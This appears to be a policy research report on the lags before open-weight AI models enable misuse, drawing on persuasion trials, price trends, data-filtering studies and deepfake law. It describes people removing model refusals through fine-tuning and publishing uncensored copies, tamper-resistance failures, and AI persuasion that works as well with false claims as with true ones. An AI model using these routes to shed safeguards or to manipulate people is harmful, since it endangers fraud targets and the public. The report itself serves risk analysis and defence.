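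Researchers could shorten the delay by keeping a trial running with three groups, one with the internet alone, one with the current frontier model and one with the best open model, and replacing the models as new ones appear. They could also check, across several models, whether cheap written tests predict the uplift measured in trials. If they do, analysts could estimate a new open model's uplift on the day of its release. One trial in which participants mixed models cannot show whether the tests predict uplift.

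### Persuasion, where the outcome is easy to measure

Researchers can study fraud and propaganda without a laboratory trial, by measuring whether a short online conversation gets people to hand over money or change their minds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) did this for the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

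In the experiment on money, each participant chatted by text with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 professional fundraisers, or, in the control group, with an AI that talked about something unrelated. The fundraisers' firm had collected money for the charity Save the Children for seven years. After the chat, each participant received a one-pound bonus and could give any part of it to that charity. Compared with the control group, participants gave 6.6 pence more on average after talking to a fundraiser and 21.3 pence more after talking to Claude.

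This outcome is much closer to the harm than a virology test is to an attack. The person gives real money, although one pound for a well-known charity is a smaller and more comfortable request than a fraudster would make. The baseline is also right for a business that now pays people to persuade others. Success was common enough, and conversations short enough, to give a clear answer. The median conversation lasted ten minutes, so more than 900 conversations of that length would fit in the 156 hours that Hong and colleagues scheduled for one participant. Hackenburg and colleagues published their results in June 2026, about a month after their last conversation and four months after the release of Opus 4.6.

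How much it matters that an effect fades depends on the harm. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. Among those who replied, AI had originally moved political opinions by 12.9 points on a 100-point scale, and 1.9 points of that remained after a median of ten months. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new gift about four and a half months later. Someone trying to change votes far in advance would lose most of the uplift, while a fraudster who already has the money would be unaffected by the fading.

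All six models in the political experiments were closed, so the study gives no uplift lag either, but it suggests the lag could be short. AI out-persuaded champion debaters by 4.6 points, but an AI limited to human typing speed and message length only matched the debaters after they had been coached. Persuasiveness closely followed the number of checkable claims in a conversation, which averaged about 37 for the unrestricted AI and 12 for the restricted one. False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. An open-weight model that quickly writes long messages full of checkable claims may therefore persuade nearly as well as a frontier model, even if it reasons less well and gets more facts wrong. Testing this would only require running the same experiment on an open model, with the same charity and one-pound bonus.

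## Working out when misuse becomes affordable

An open-weight model that persuades strangers as well as Claude does is useless to a fraudster if each conversation costs more than it brings in. The *cost lag* is the time from when a capability first appears in a frontier model until running a model for the misuse costs less than the misuse is worth to the actor. It determines $c_r$, the date when a route becomes cheap enough.

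Take a single attempt at the harm. Let $q$ be the chance that it succeeds, $V$ what a success is worth to the actor, $c$ the cost of the computation, $h$ the cost of human labour and $k$ the cost of the risk of being caught. The attempt pays when

$$qV > c + h + k.$$

The cost of the risk is the chance of getting caught multiplied by what the actor would pay to avoid the consequences. Someone who gets caught once in a million attempts, and would pay $50,000 to avoid the consequences, bears a cost of 5 cents per attempt. $V$ need not be a financial gain either. For a person harassing a former partner, it is the most that person would spend to do so.

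### Cost per success

Dividing both sides by $q$ gives

$$V > \frac{c + h + k}{q}.$$

The right-hand side is the *cost per success*, the average amount an actor spends to succeed once, including what they spend on failed attempts. This is the figure to compare with what the crime brings in.

AI companies advertise a price per million tokens, which can fall while the average cost per success rises. Suppose an older model costs $10 per million tokens, uses 20,000 tokens on a task and succeeds half the time. An attempt costs 20 cents and a success costs 40 cents on average. A newer model costs $2 per million tokens, but it reasons at length, uses 200,000 tokens and succeeds 80% of the time. An attempt now costs 40 cents and a success costs 50 cents.

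If someone has to spend a dollar's worth of time checking each attempt, a success costs $2.40 with the older model and $1.75 with the newer one, so the newer model becomes the cheaper option. When labour is the main expense, a model's success rate matters more than its price.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in the MIT study *The Price of Progress*, measured the cost of running a whole benchmark by multiplying the tokens each model used by the price per token. They did this because reasoning models can be cheaper per token and still cost more to run.

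For tasks that people are already paid to do, the cost of human labor sets another threshold. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, compared the cost of tasks that models had solved with what a human would have cost. For tasks of the length that models complete half the time, the AI cost roughly 3% as much as a human, and that share has not been rising. A criminal group that pays people to do such work would therefore save money by switching to AI even if prices fell no further. Models failed more often at longer tasks, but the longer tasks they did solve were more likely to be cheap compared with human labor. A model's price is most likely to be an obstacle for very short jobs, such as sending one message.

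### A fraud that does not pay yet

The numbers in this example are invented. A fraud earns $500 from one target in 10,000, or an average of 5 cents per attempt. A model can hold the conversation, but each conversation costs 40 cents. Each success therefore costs $4,000, so the fraudster would lose $3,500 for every victim.

If labour and risk cost nothing, the fraud pays once the conversation costs less than 5 cents, an eightfold fall. If prices fall by a factor of $f$ each year, the wait in months is

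$$t = 12 \times \frac{\ln 8}{\ln f}.$$

The wait is about 16 months with $f = 5$ and about 11 months with $f = 10$. If an open-weight model as persuasive as the frontier model arrives after seven months, this fraud begins at the cost date, because that is the later of the two.

The wait changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Prices fall 5 times a year | Prices fall 10 times a year |
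|---|---|---|
| None | 16 months | 11 months |
| One target in 5,000 pays up | 10 months | 7 months |
| Labour and risk cost 3 cents per attempt | 22 months | 16 months |
| Labour and risk cost 5 cents or more per attempt | never | never |

The 40 cents has to be an average over everyone the fraudster contacts. If a full conversation costs 40 cents but only one person in ten replies, the average is about 4 cents and the fraud is already profitable. Anyone estimating a real case needs the reply rate as well as the price of a conversation.

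The date also depends on the targets. If one person in 1,000 on a carefully chosen list would pay, each attempt earns 50 cents on average and is worth making at today's price. Each fall in price makes a less promising list worth trying, so defenders should expect the number of attempts to grow over months instead of starting on one day.

Figures for real returns are hard to find. In the donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, a chat with Claude added 21.3 pence to the average gift, which gives a rough ceiling for small requests. Strangers approached by a fraudster would probably give less on average, unless the fraudster asked for much larger sums.

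### An intrusion that pays on the first day

A break-in might instead be worth $100,000, with one attempt in 100 succeeding and each attempt costing $40 of computing, a hundred times as much as the conversation. These numbers are also invented. The cost per success is $4,000, as in the fraud, but each success is worth 200 times more. An attempt earns $1,000 on average, or $960 after the computing bill. If computing prices fell tenfold, it would leave $996, and that increase is too small to tempt any criminal who had passed up $960.

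The cost lag for this harm is zero, so misuse becomes affordable as soon as a model is good enough. Researchers have measured costs of a similar order of magnitude for hacking. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

Comparing $qV$ with today's cost per attempt quickly shows which harms depend on the price of the model. Cost matters for fraud against the general public, spam and mass harassment, because they need thousands of attempts and each one earns almost nothing. It hardly matters for ransomware against a hospital or spying on a company. In biology, the laboratory costs so much more than the computing that the price of the model doesn't affect when misuse becomes affordable. Scale also matters, since harassing one person is cheap at any recent price, but harassing 50,000 people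 with individually written messages may not be. For propaganda, the date depends on the budget, because a state with a large budget can already afford conversations that a small group has to wait for.

Some capabilities are expensive when they first appear. Gundlach and colleagues note that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model, at high effort, on the ARC-AGI visual puzzles. An ability that cost this much would be worth using immediately for a crime that brought in $100,000. If prices fell tenfold a year, the cost would fall to $3 per task after three years.

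### How fast prices are falling

Published estimates of how fast prices fall range from about 40% a year to a factor of 900 a year. They cover different prices over different periods.

Epoch AI took performance levels that earlier models had reached on six benchmarks and tracked the price per token of the cheapest model that could match each one. The price of matching GPT-4's score on graduate-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 per year. GPT-4 itself cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4, a small model that anyone can download, beat its score at 12 cents per million tokens. Across all the performance levels, prices fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 per year. Epoch AI was unsure whether the fastest declines would last, because they had all come in the most recent year, and its data stop in early 2025.

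Gundlach and colleagues used prices from April 2024 to November 2025, along with token counts. Among models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year. The fall was slower by almost a factor of two when they included all models. Their estimate for software engineering is much less certain because they had only 21 prices for that field.

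The rate also depended on the score required. On the science questions, the cost of reaching the highest band of scores fell by a factor of 31 a year, compared with 1.7 for the lowest band. The fraudster's eightfold fall in cost would take seven months at the faster rate and almost four years at the slower one. An ability that was at the frontier a year ago is therefore likely to get cheaper much faster than one that small models have had for a long time.

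Misuse often requires an open-weight model, since a closed service can refuse or ban the user. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell slightly more slowly for open models than for closed ones. But by November 2025, most of the best-value models at low and middling cost were open, and closed models were ahead mainly at the highest scores. The cheapest model that converses fluently enough for a fraudster is therefore probably an open one.

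Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much slower fall. Zhu gave each model an ability score based on up to 64 benchmarks, collected 21,024 list prices, and estimated how the price of equal ability changed from month to month. Between January 2025 and July 2026 the price per token fell about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. It did not fall in the last seven months of that period. Some of the benchmarks that connect old models to new ones showed signs that models had trained on the questions. Without those benchmarks, the estimated fall is about 29% a year, and the interval includes zero.

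Zhu also tried to estimate the price per completed task, the closest of these measures to cost per success. The data do not establish a decline, but they cannot rule out a large one either, because Zhu had only one count of the tokens each model used, from July or August 2026, and had to apply it to every earlier month. Emberson and Roodman, whose 2026 estimate Zhu describes, found that the cost of completing tasks, tracked across models and reasoning settings, has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Epoch AI used the same figure in September 2026 to argue that AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology. Zhu's task data cover only 14 of the 87 models behind that estimate, too few to test it.

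| Who made the estimate | What got cheaper | Fall per year | Time for an eightfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | tokens from the cheapest model with GPT-4's science score | 40 times | 7 months |
| Emberson and Roodman | completing a task | 13 times | 10 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | reaching a given benchmark score | 5 to 10 times | 11 to 16 months |
| Zhu | tokens from the cheapest model above a set ability | 1.6 to 2.3 times | 30 to 54 months |
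| Zhu | tokens of equal ability, across the whole market | 1.7 times | 49 months |

Part of the disagreement arises because Zhu's index gives every listed model equal weight, including expensive ones that few people use, whereas a criminal can choose the cheapest model that works. But Zhu's figures for the cheapest model that is capable enough are also far below the other studies'.

The period also matters, since the other studies include 2023 or 2024, when prices fell quickly. Following one benchmark can overstate how fast prices fell, because a small, cheap model tuned for that test will reach the required score without matching the older model in other respects. Zhu's combined ability score reduces that problem.

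One of Zhu's side results is closer to those of the studies that found faster price declines. Among 56 models with usage records from one marketplace in 2025, the price of equal ability fell about sevenfold in a year. Weighted by use, it fell more than twentyfold, evidently because customers were moving to the models whose prices had dropped most for their ability. The result covers only one year and one marketplace, but someone trying to profit from fraud can be expected to switch models in the same way.

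A defender planning against fraud should therefore use the 5-to-10-fold range and prepare for its fast end, though the fall can stall for half a year, as Zhu's index did in 2026. Zhu's monthly figures are also a reason to treat the formula for $t$ as approximate. Half of the index's total decline came in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered it. Listed prices of models already on sale fell only about 7% a year. Because the cost of a misuse tends to drop when a new model comes out, the calculation is worth redoing after each cheap release.

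The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that running costs will remain a burden as AI progress depends more on computing at the moment of use. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* agrees that users pay these costs every time, whereas a developer can spread the cost of training over all its customers, but argues that the cost of any given capability falls rapidly. Both points apply to misuse. The publisher of an open model has already paid for the training, so a criminal's only computing cost is running the model. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the leading models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year even as older abilities got cheaper. High-volume misuse of a new ability can therefore be too expensive at first, even for someone who has the weights.

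### When the model fits on a gaming card

Most users of open-weight models pay a hosting company by the token, and that company can still close their accounts. Someone who runs a model on their own computer has no intermediary who can cut them off, and after buying the machine they pay for little except electricity.

In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best models that could run on one top gaming card, which cost under $2,500, matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, EXAONE 4.0 32B, which LG released in July 2025, scored 74% on the graduate-level science questions, while OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% seven months earlier. The two models were also one point apart on Artificial Analysis's index. Epoch AI added that developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

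In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicted that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 would run on a single gaming card in roughly 18 months, late in 2027, and called this conservative. CAISI put GLM-5.2 six months behind the frontier, so models that run on a gaming card would trail the frontier by about two years, which is longer than Epoch AI's figure. Osman's forecast is one practitioner's guess, while Epoch AI's figure is a measurement that predates the large open models of 2026. A reasonable range for planning is one to two years.

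In the invented fraud, a fraudster who buys the card pays $2,500 at the start, which five victims would cover, and then almost nothing for each further conversation. Buying therefore suits high-volume misuse, provided the model is persuasive enough and the fraudster can set it up. A criminal who expects only one or two victims would do better renting. The rental date is thus usually the earliest date on which a misuse is profitable. From the gaming-card date, no company is left that could notice the misuse and stop it.

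### Falling costs and the number of actors

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), written for RAND, models a government trying to keep an AI capability from dangerous actors. Each actor weighs what the capability is worth to it against the cost of acquiring it. As in Pilz and colleagues' model, the capability gets cheaper to reproduce after its first demonstration, so more actors find it worth acquiring. Enforcement takes more work as the number of actors who want the capability rises further above the number the government will tolerate. Controls can therefore weaken even if the policy doesn't change.

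As an invented example, suppose a capability costs $1 million to acquire. Ten actors value it at more than that, 100 at more than $100,000, and 1,000 at more than $10,000. If the cost falls tenfold a year, the number willing to pay for it grows from 10 to 1,000 in two years. The government accepts 8 of them and has the staff to watch 200 others, so it loses control when the number passes 208, after about 16 months.

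If export controls on chips triple the cost, the government keeps control for about 21 months, less than six months longer than without them. Doubling the number of actors it can watch, with no change in cost, adds about three and a half months. Each measure adds a fixed amount of time while the cost keeps falling, so both have to be repeated to keep working. Sytsma similarly concludes that such controls provide a limited window, which governments can lengthen by investing in kinds of enforcement that do not get much more expensive as the number of actors rises.

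Controls that raise the cost of acquisition also deter only actors for whom the capability is barely worth its price. A rich state that values it at $50 million will still buy it at three times the price. Sytsma finds that a control regime fails only if three conditions hold at once, and that policy can influence two of them, so failure is not inevitable.

In the model, the cost of acquisition falls gradually, which fits a capability that each actor has to reproduce or steal. When a developer publishes the weights of a capable AI model, the cost of acquisition drops to almost nothing in a day, and only the running cost and the other requirements of the harm still hold actors back. In the example, all thousand actors would then want the capability at once.

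Sytsma advises governments to use the delay created by controls to govern the inputs that turn a capability into harm, since these may stay scarce after the models become common. Narayanan and Kapoor use the same idea to argue for screening DNA orders.

For fraud, the affordability condition shows how controlling the inputs could delay the harm or make it unprofitable. The fraudster needs bank accounts to receive the money and some way to reach thousands of people. If banks recovered half of every theft, the return would fall to 2.5 cents per attempt and the fraud would begin four or five months later. If banks instead closed the receiving accounts so quickly that each victim cost the fraudster $500 in new accounts, each attempt would cost 5 cents more, and the fraud would not pay even if the model were free.

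## How soon unskilled people can use an open model for harm

Someone who can afford to run a model may still not know how to set it up or what to do with its answers. The *ease-of-use lag* is the time from a capability's first appearance in a frontier model until people without specialist skill can use it without safeguards. This lag determines $e_r$, the date when a route becomes easy enough for the actor.

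Training an open-weight model to refuse harmful requests adds little to this lag, because people with the weights can remove the refusals quickly and cheaply, as UK AISI notes. Some models don't need this change. For example, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's hacking tasks as released. Most of the lag comes from what a novice still has to find, run, understand or do by hand.

### What others can package for a novice

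The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, sorts the people who might misuse an open model into four groups. Ordinary users don't alter the model and rely on what others publish. Skilled developers can alter it with public tools on one powerful machine. Professional teams can retrain it and build software around it, and well-resourced actors have money and computing comparable to a model developer's. A professional team can publish an altered copy that anyone can download, so ordinary users don't need the other groups' skills.

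| What a novice needs | Can somebody supply it once for everyone? |
|---|---|
| A copy that does not refuse | Yes, by publishing one |
| Hardware | Yes, by hosting the model |
| Tools the model can use, such as a web browser | Yes, by building an application |
| Judgement about the model's answers | Partly, if the model can check its own work |
| Materials and practical skill | No |

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) surveys public sites and counts 3,471 models whose makers had deliberately weakened the safeguards, all published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. Other people published 8,164 further copies of these models, compressed to run on ordinary computers.

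At least 1,055 accounts published originals, and a novice only has to wait for the fastest of them. Suppose $n$ groups work independently, each with the same constant chance of finishing per month and an average finishing time of $T$ months. The first group then finishes after $T/n$ months on average. If 20 groups would each need ten months, the first copy appears after about two weeks on average. For the largest models, $n$ is much smaller because few people have the machines to work on them.

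Size is also the main difficulty in running a copy. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed. Even at half a byte each, they take up 1,400 gigabytes, about 44 times the 32 gigabytes of memory on a top gaming card. In the survey by 10a Labs, 41% of the entries had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on many laptops. The altered models that novices can most easily run at home are therefore far weaker than the open models that analysts compare with the frontier.

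People can use an open model without a special computer by paying a hosting company. 10a Labs found one selling access to an altered model for 20 cents per million input tokens.

A lack of programs that use altered models seems to have held novices back more than a lack of the models themselves. 10a Labs found 1,643 programs on the code-sharing site GitHub that use such models or recommend them. People published about 30 a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, as a popular catalogue of ready-to-run models matured. The supply of altered models jumped only that November, from about 89 originals a month to about 338, when part of the work of altering them became automated. Some of the programs need almost no skill, and 110 of them connect to a messaging app where the user only has to type.

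Judgement is harder to package in software. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, even though the simulation had no defenders. An experienced hacker could take over at that point, but a novice could not. For a long task like this, novices may have to wait for a more capable open model, however convenient the software is. An analyst can record that wait as a later $u_r$ or a later $e_r$. The choice doesn't affect $D$, because the formula takes the latest date on the route.

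Downloading a model doesn't give someone a laboratory or practical skill, as the novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues found. For harms that require both, $m_r$, the date for materials and practical skill, usually determines how soon unskilled people can use an open model to cause harm.

### Documented cases and sellers' claims

The clearest public cases of unskilled people using AI for crime involve chatbots hosted by companies, which are easier to use than a downloaded model. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that someone in Britain had used Claude to build ransomware and had sold it on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic judged that this person depended on AI to make the program work, and it closed the account. In October 2024 a Tokyo court convicted a 25-year-old man without technical training who had used free chatbots to write ransomware.

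These cases are good evidence that a novice can get a malicious program written, but weaker evidence that a novice can carry out an attack with it, which also requires getting into a network and collecting a ransom. The British seller had packaged the program for others, so the buyers needed even less skill.

Sellers' claims deserve less weight. In November 2025 Google reported that the underground market for AI tools had matured, with sellers offering several products for phishing, writing malware and finding software flaws. Advertisements suggest demand, but they are poor evidence that a product works, because sellers gain by exaggerating and buyers who are cheated are unlikely to go to the police.

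Counts of published programs have a similar weakness. 10a Labs classed 411 of the 1,643 applications (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for purposes such as hacking, fraud or making malware. It used OpenAI's GPT-5 to classify the applications, and no human checked the results. 10a Labs did not count users or victims, and some of these programs may hardly work.

A pilot study by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point found almost no guardrails on altered open-weight models. The study is evidence of what a terrorist could ask such a model, but not of what terrorists have done. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that researchers at the security company Dream found that an automated attack on Taiwan's government used open-source AI agents, but the attackers may have been highly skilled.

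There is little public evidence of novices doing serious damage with a downloaded language model, partly because nobody can monitor how people use the copies. OpenAI found that malicious users mostly speed up methods they already know, but this finding covers only people using OpenAI's own services.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

If a model never learned something, removing its refusals won't bring the knowledge out. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* by training several small language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens of text.

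One model was trained on all the text. For the others, a program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats. The stricter filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training text. The milder filter did the same to the main text, but in the last phase of training it kept the flagged documents that a small AI classifier judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

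The researchers then measured what the models knew about sensitive but publicly discussed biology, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They first had to fix the standard test, because a model could score 46% by always picking the longest of the four answers. They removed every question that three other models could guess from the answers alone. They also made a harder version in which the model judges each answer separately. On that version, the filtered models scored about as well as chance, with no visible loss of general knowledge.

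The researchers then trained the models on the kind of biology text the filter had removed. The filtered models still resisted relearning it after 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards developers add after training. Further training on unrelated text quickly weakened those added safeguards but did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

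O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps of extra training, which took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, is not much in absolute terms. They think an attacker's bottleneck would be good training text, since the harmless stand-in dataset and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make. A novice could not do this work, but one capable group could do it and publish the result for novices to use. Filtering lengthens novices' lag only until a group does this.

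A filtered model can also use information that someone puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. An added safeguard that disrupts a model's handling of harmful topics prevented this, but none of their defences held when the researchers both supplied the abstract and trained the model further.

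This limit matters because current models can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if the information is easy to find, a person could find it without the model, so the model adds little. That argument is stronger for experts than for novices, who often need someone to explain what they have found. It is unclear whether a model that lacks knowledge of a field can search it as well as one that has it. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) know of no direct test with large models.

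A more basic objection is that filtering itself may add little resistance. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that an unfiltered model gains similar resistance if someone changes the mathematical form of its parameters, which takes few resources. If that is right, the long resistance of the filtered models may mostly reflect how their parameters respond to training. The objection applies to how easily someone can teach a filtered model the missing material. The model would still lack the knowledge when a novice first downloads it.

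Filtering training data has so far worked best for removing whole fields of scientific knowledge. It does much less to stop a model from writing abusive text or complying with a harmful request, because neither requires rare facts. Hacking is a difficult case because defenders and ordinary programmers use the same knowledge.

Results also depend on how much training text a developer removes. OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's training text for hazardous biology and roughly halved several biology datasets. The model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model trained without that cut. Halving some datasets is much milder than removing every flagged document, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

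### Harder-to-alter models and worst-case tests

Some researchers try to make refusals survive changes to a model after training. They often report that their methods withstand thousands of training examples, but when other researchers attack these methods, the best hold for only several hundred training steps, according to Casper and colleagues. The methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Casper and colleagues conclude that anyone can undo a model's safeguards with enough effort, so the realistic aim is to make the work laborious. However, once one group published an altered copy, anyone who downloaded it would avoid that work.

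Before release, a developer can also test how dangerous a capable attacker could make a model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* assumes an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and at least a million dollars for computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch.

The altered gpt-oss improved substantially in biology, partly because it had stopped refusing, but it barely improved in hacking. The released version had never refused the hacking tests, and most of its failures were general ones such as wasting time or misusing tools. No version completed any of the simulated networks without hints, and neither did OpenAI's closed model o3. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that the altered model did not reach the "High" level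 of danger in biology, chemistry or hacking.

This is useful evidence about novices, because they depend on what stronger groups can produce and publish. If a well-funded team cannot get a dangerous ability out of a model, nobody can package that ability for novices. However, the result applies only to the methods of 2025. OpenAI's researchers had limited training data and used simple software around the model, and they acknowledge that they may have underestimated its maximum ability.

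OpenAI also estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of its professional-level hacking exercises. That many attempts may be practical against software on the attacker's own machine, but they would be easy to notice against a live system.

Few developers publish adversarial retraining tests. Casper and colleagues know of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported running one before release.

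A staged release gives defenders a little more time. Axios reports that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks and let selected security partners use the model in controlled environments first. Two weeks is enough to fix some software flaws, but not to build defences that take months.

Hosting platforms could lengthen the lag by acting against the people who publish compressed copies of altered models. Three accounts published 52% of the copies that 10a Labs counted, so removing a few accounts would affect far more copies than pursuing more than a thousand producers. One of the three accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs notes that other copies of that account's models remain.

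### Telling a short lag from a long one

The lag is close to zero when the model's output is itself the harm, a small model is good enough, and people already have applications that accept a new model. Threatening messages and simple scam texts meet these conditions, as do fake nude images, which people can already make with easy-to-use tools. In the invented example, novices had to wait three months longer than the skilled group for a tool. If an existing application could use the new model at once, both groups would be ready in month 9, and the novices' slack would fall from zero to minus three months.

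The lag is longer when the useful model is too large for a home computer and nobody hosts an altered copy, or when the task has many steps and the model stalls partway. A single release can remove both obstacles, so a long lag today is not a reason to delay defences that take a long time to build.

Downloads are the easiest sign to follow. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identifies 11,598 altered language models on Hugging Face, with an average of 15,461 downloads, or about 179 million in total. Downloads vary widely between models. The tenth most popular had about 2.6 million, so the top ten accounted for at least 14% of the total. Download counts also overstate the number of people downloading, because one person or an automated program can download the same model repeatedly. They are most useful for comparing models, such as checking whether altered copies of a strong new model are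 spreading faster than those of its predecessor.

Analysts can also record when the first altered copy of each important open model appears, when a version can run on a gaming graphics card, when a company first hosts one, and when the first application uses it. The packaging delay is the time from the release of the weights to the last of these steps that novices need. If the delay shrinks from one model to the next, defenders should expect it to be short for the next one too. Dates from public sites give only an upper limit on the delay, since criminals may trade altered models and applications privately first.

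None of these dates shows that novices succeed. AISI grades 18 of 70 hacking tasks as suitable for a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst with little security experience, but the grade reflects who could solve the task unaided. To learn who can get a model to solve it, researchers have to test people. They could give an open model, publicly available applications and a harmless version of the task to two groups, one of specialists and one of recruits without relevant skills. If both groups fail, the model is too weak and better applications would not help. If only the novices fail, one good application might be enough for them to succeed, and defenders should plan as if novices will be ready soon after the specialists.

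## Harms for which specialised open tools came first

The lags measured so far all start when a frontier model first shows a dangerous ability. Some harms have no such starting point, because people could download a program built for the job before any general-purpose model could do it. In the invented example, a cheap specialised tool appeared six months before the frontier model, so defenders had no window in which to prepare. Sexual images made without consent are a real case, and fraudsters who clone the voice of a victim's relative also use specialised programs. Most of the AI tools biologists use to design proteins and genes were also open from the start, but they produce only a design on a computer.

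### Fake nude images since 2019

A *deepfake* is a fabricated image, video or recording of a real person that seems authentic. The word dates from 2017. In June 2019 an anonymous developer released DeepNude, an application that turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude. The developer withdrew it within days, after press coverage, but copies kept circulating. Anyone with a photograph could use it, so uplift, low cost and ease of use arrived together. No closed model had offered the same ability before.

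General-purpose image generators came later. OpenAI presented DALL-E, which makes pictures from written descriptions, in 2021 and the much better DALL-E 2 in 2022, and kept both closed. Stable Diffusion, an open-weight generator from Stability AI, came out the same year as DALL-E 2. By then people had been able to make fake nudes with downloaded software for three years, but an analyst comparing DALL-E 2 with Stable Diffusion would have found a closed period of less than a year and might have advised schools to prepare during it.

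Open generators did make the problem bigger. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted downloadable models that imitate real people on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. Most are small add-ons that teach an open generator one person's appearance. The researchers found 34,439 models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", with 14.9 million downloads in total since the site opened in November 2022. The earliest dated from that month.

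They also hand-labelled 15,349 versions of Stable Diffusion and of Flux, a newer open generator, on Civitai and Hugging Face. Of these, 2,083 imitated an identifiable person, and 96% of the people imitated were women. Many were film stars and musicians, but one person described as a celebrity had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

Counting models that imitate real people doesn't show how many fake nudes are made. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models were tagged "sexy", and far fewer than 1% had an openly sexual tag. Hawkins and colleagues suspect that uploaders concealed the models' purpose, since Civitai's rules forbid sexual depictions of real people. For ethical reasons, they did not run any of the models to check the output. Their count also leaves out privately shared models, and one downloaded model can make any number of images.

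The hundred most popular "Celebrity" models account for just under 10% of downloads, so deleting them would leave most of the supply in place. Hawkins and colleagues suggest banning the busiest uploaders. One had published 975 models, but that is less than 3% of the total, and about half of the 2,804 uploaders had published only one. Hosts can keep some material out. Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models intended for child sexual abuse material, and the researchers found no model on the site built to depict real-looking minors.

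### How long the rules took

Governments have responded with rules about publishing the images and rules about the tools. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act covers publishing, and its criminal ban applies to both authentic and synthetic images (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). Platforms must remove a reported image and any known identical copies, according to the FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency.

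The European Union amended its AI Act to ban the tools themselves, and the ban began to apply on 2 December 2026. The table gives the number of months from DeepNude (June 2019) and from the first "Celebrity" model on Civitai (November 2022) to the month each rule took effect.

| Rule | Took effect | Months after DeepNude | Months after the first Civitai model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal crime to publish the images | May 2025 | 71 | 30 |
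| US platforms must remove them within 48 hours | May 2026 | 83 | 42 |
| EU ban on AI systems that make them | December 2026 | 90 | 49 |

The first nationwide US rule therefore came almost six years after the first easy tool. Some places acted sooner, so how long victims waited for a rule depended on where they lived. Hawkins and colleagues note that several US states already had rules on AI-made intimate images, and that Britain's Online Safety Act prohibited spreading deepfakes.

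The press was writing about DeepNude within days, so a late warning explains little of this delay. The US criminal ban took 71 months, and 60 of them had passed before senators introduced the bill. In Europe, negotiators reached political agreement on 7 May 2026, less than seven months before the ban applied, according to the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026). Most of the delay came before legislators took up the rule that eventually passed. Estimates of the protection time for a similar harm will therefore be years too short if they count only the legislative process.

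The US act deals with an image after someone has published it. The victim can have it removed, but the person who made it can make another, and the duty to find copies covers only identical ones. The EU rule applies earlier. The European Parliament's *AI Act* explains that providers may not put a system that can make such images on the EU market unless it has adequate technical safeguards against making them, and that deployers may not use a system for this purpose. Fines go up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

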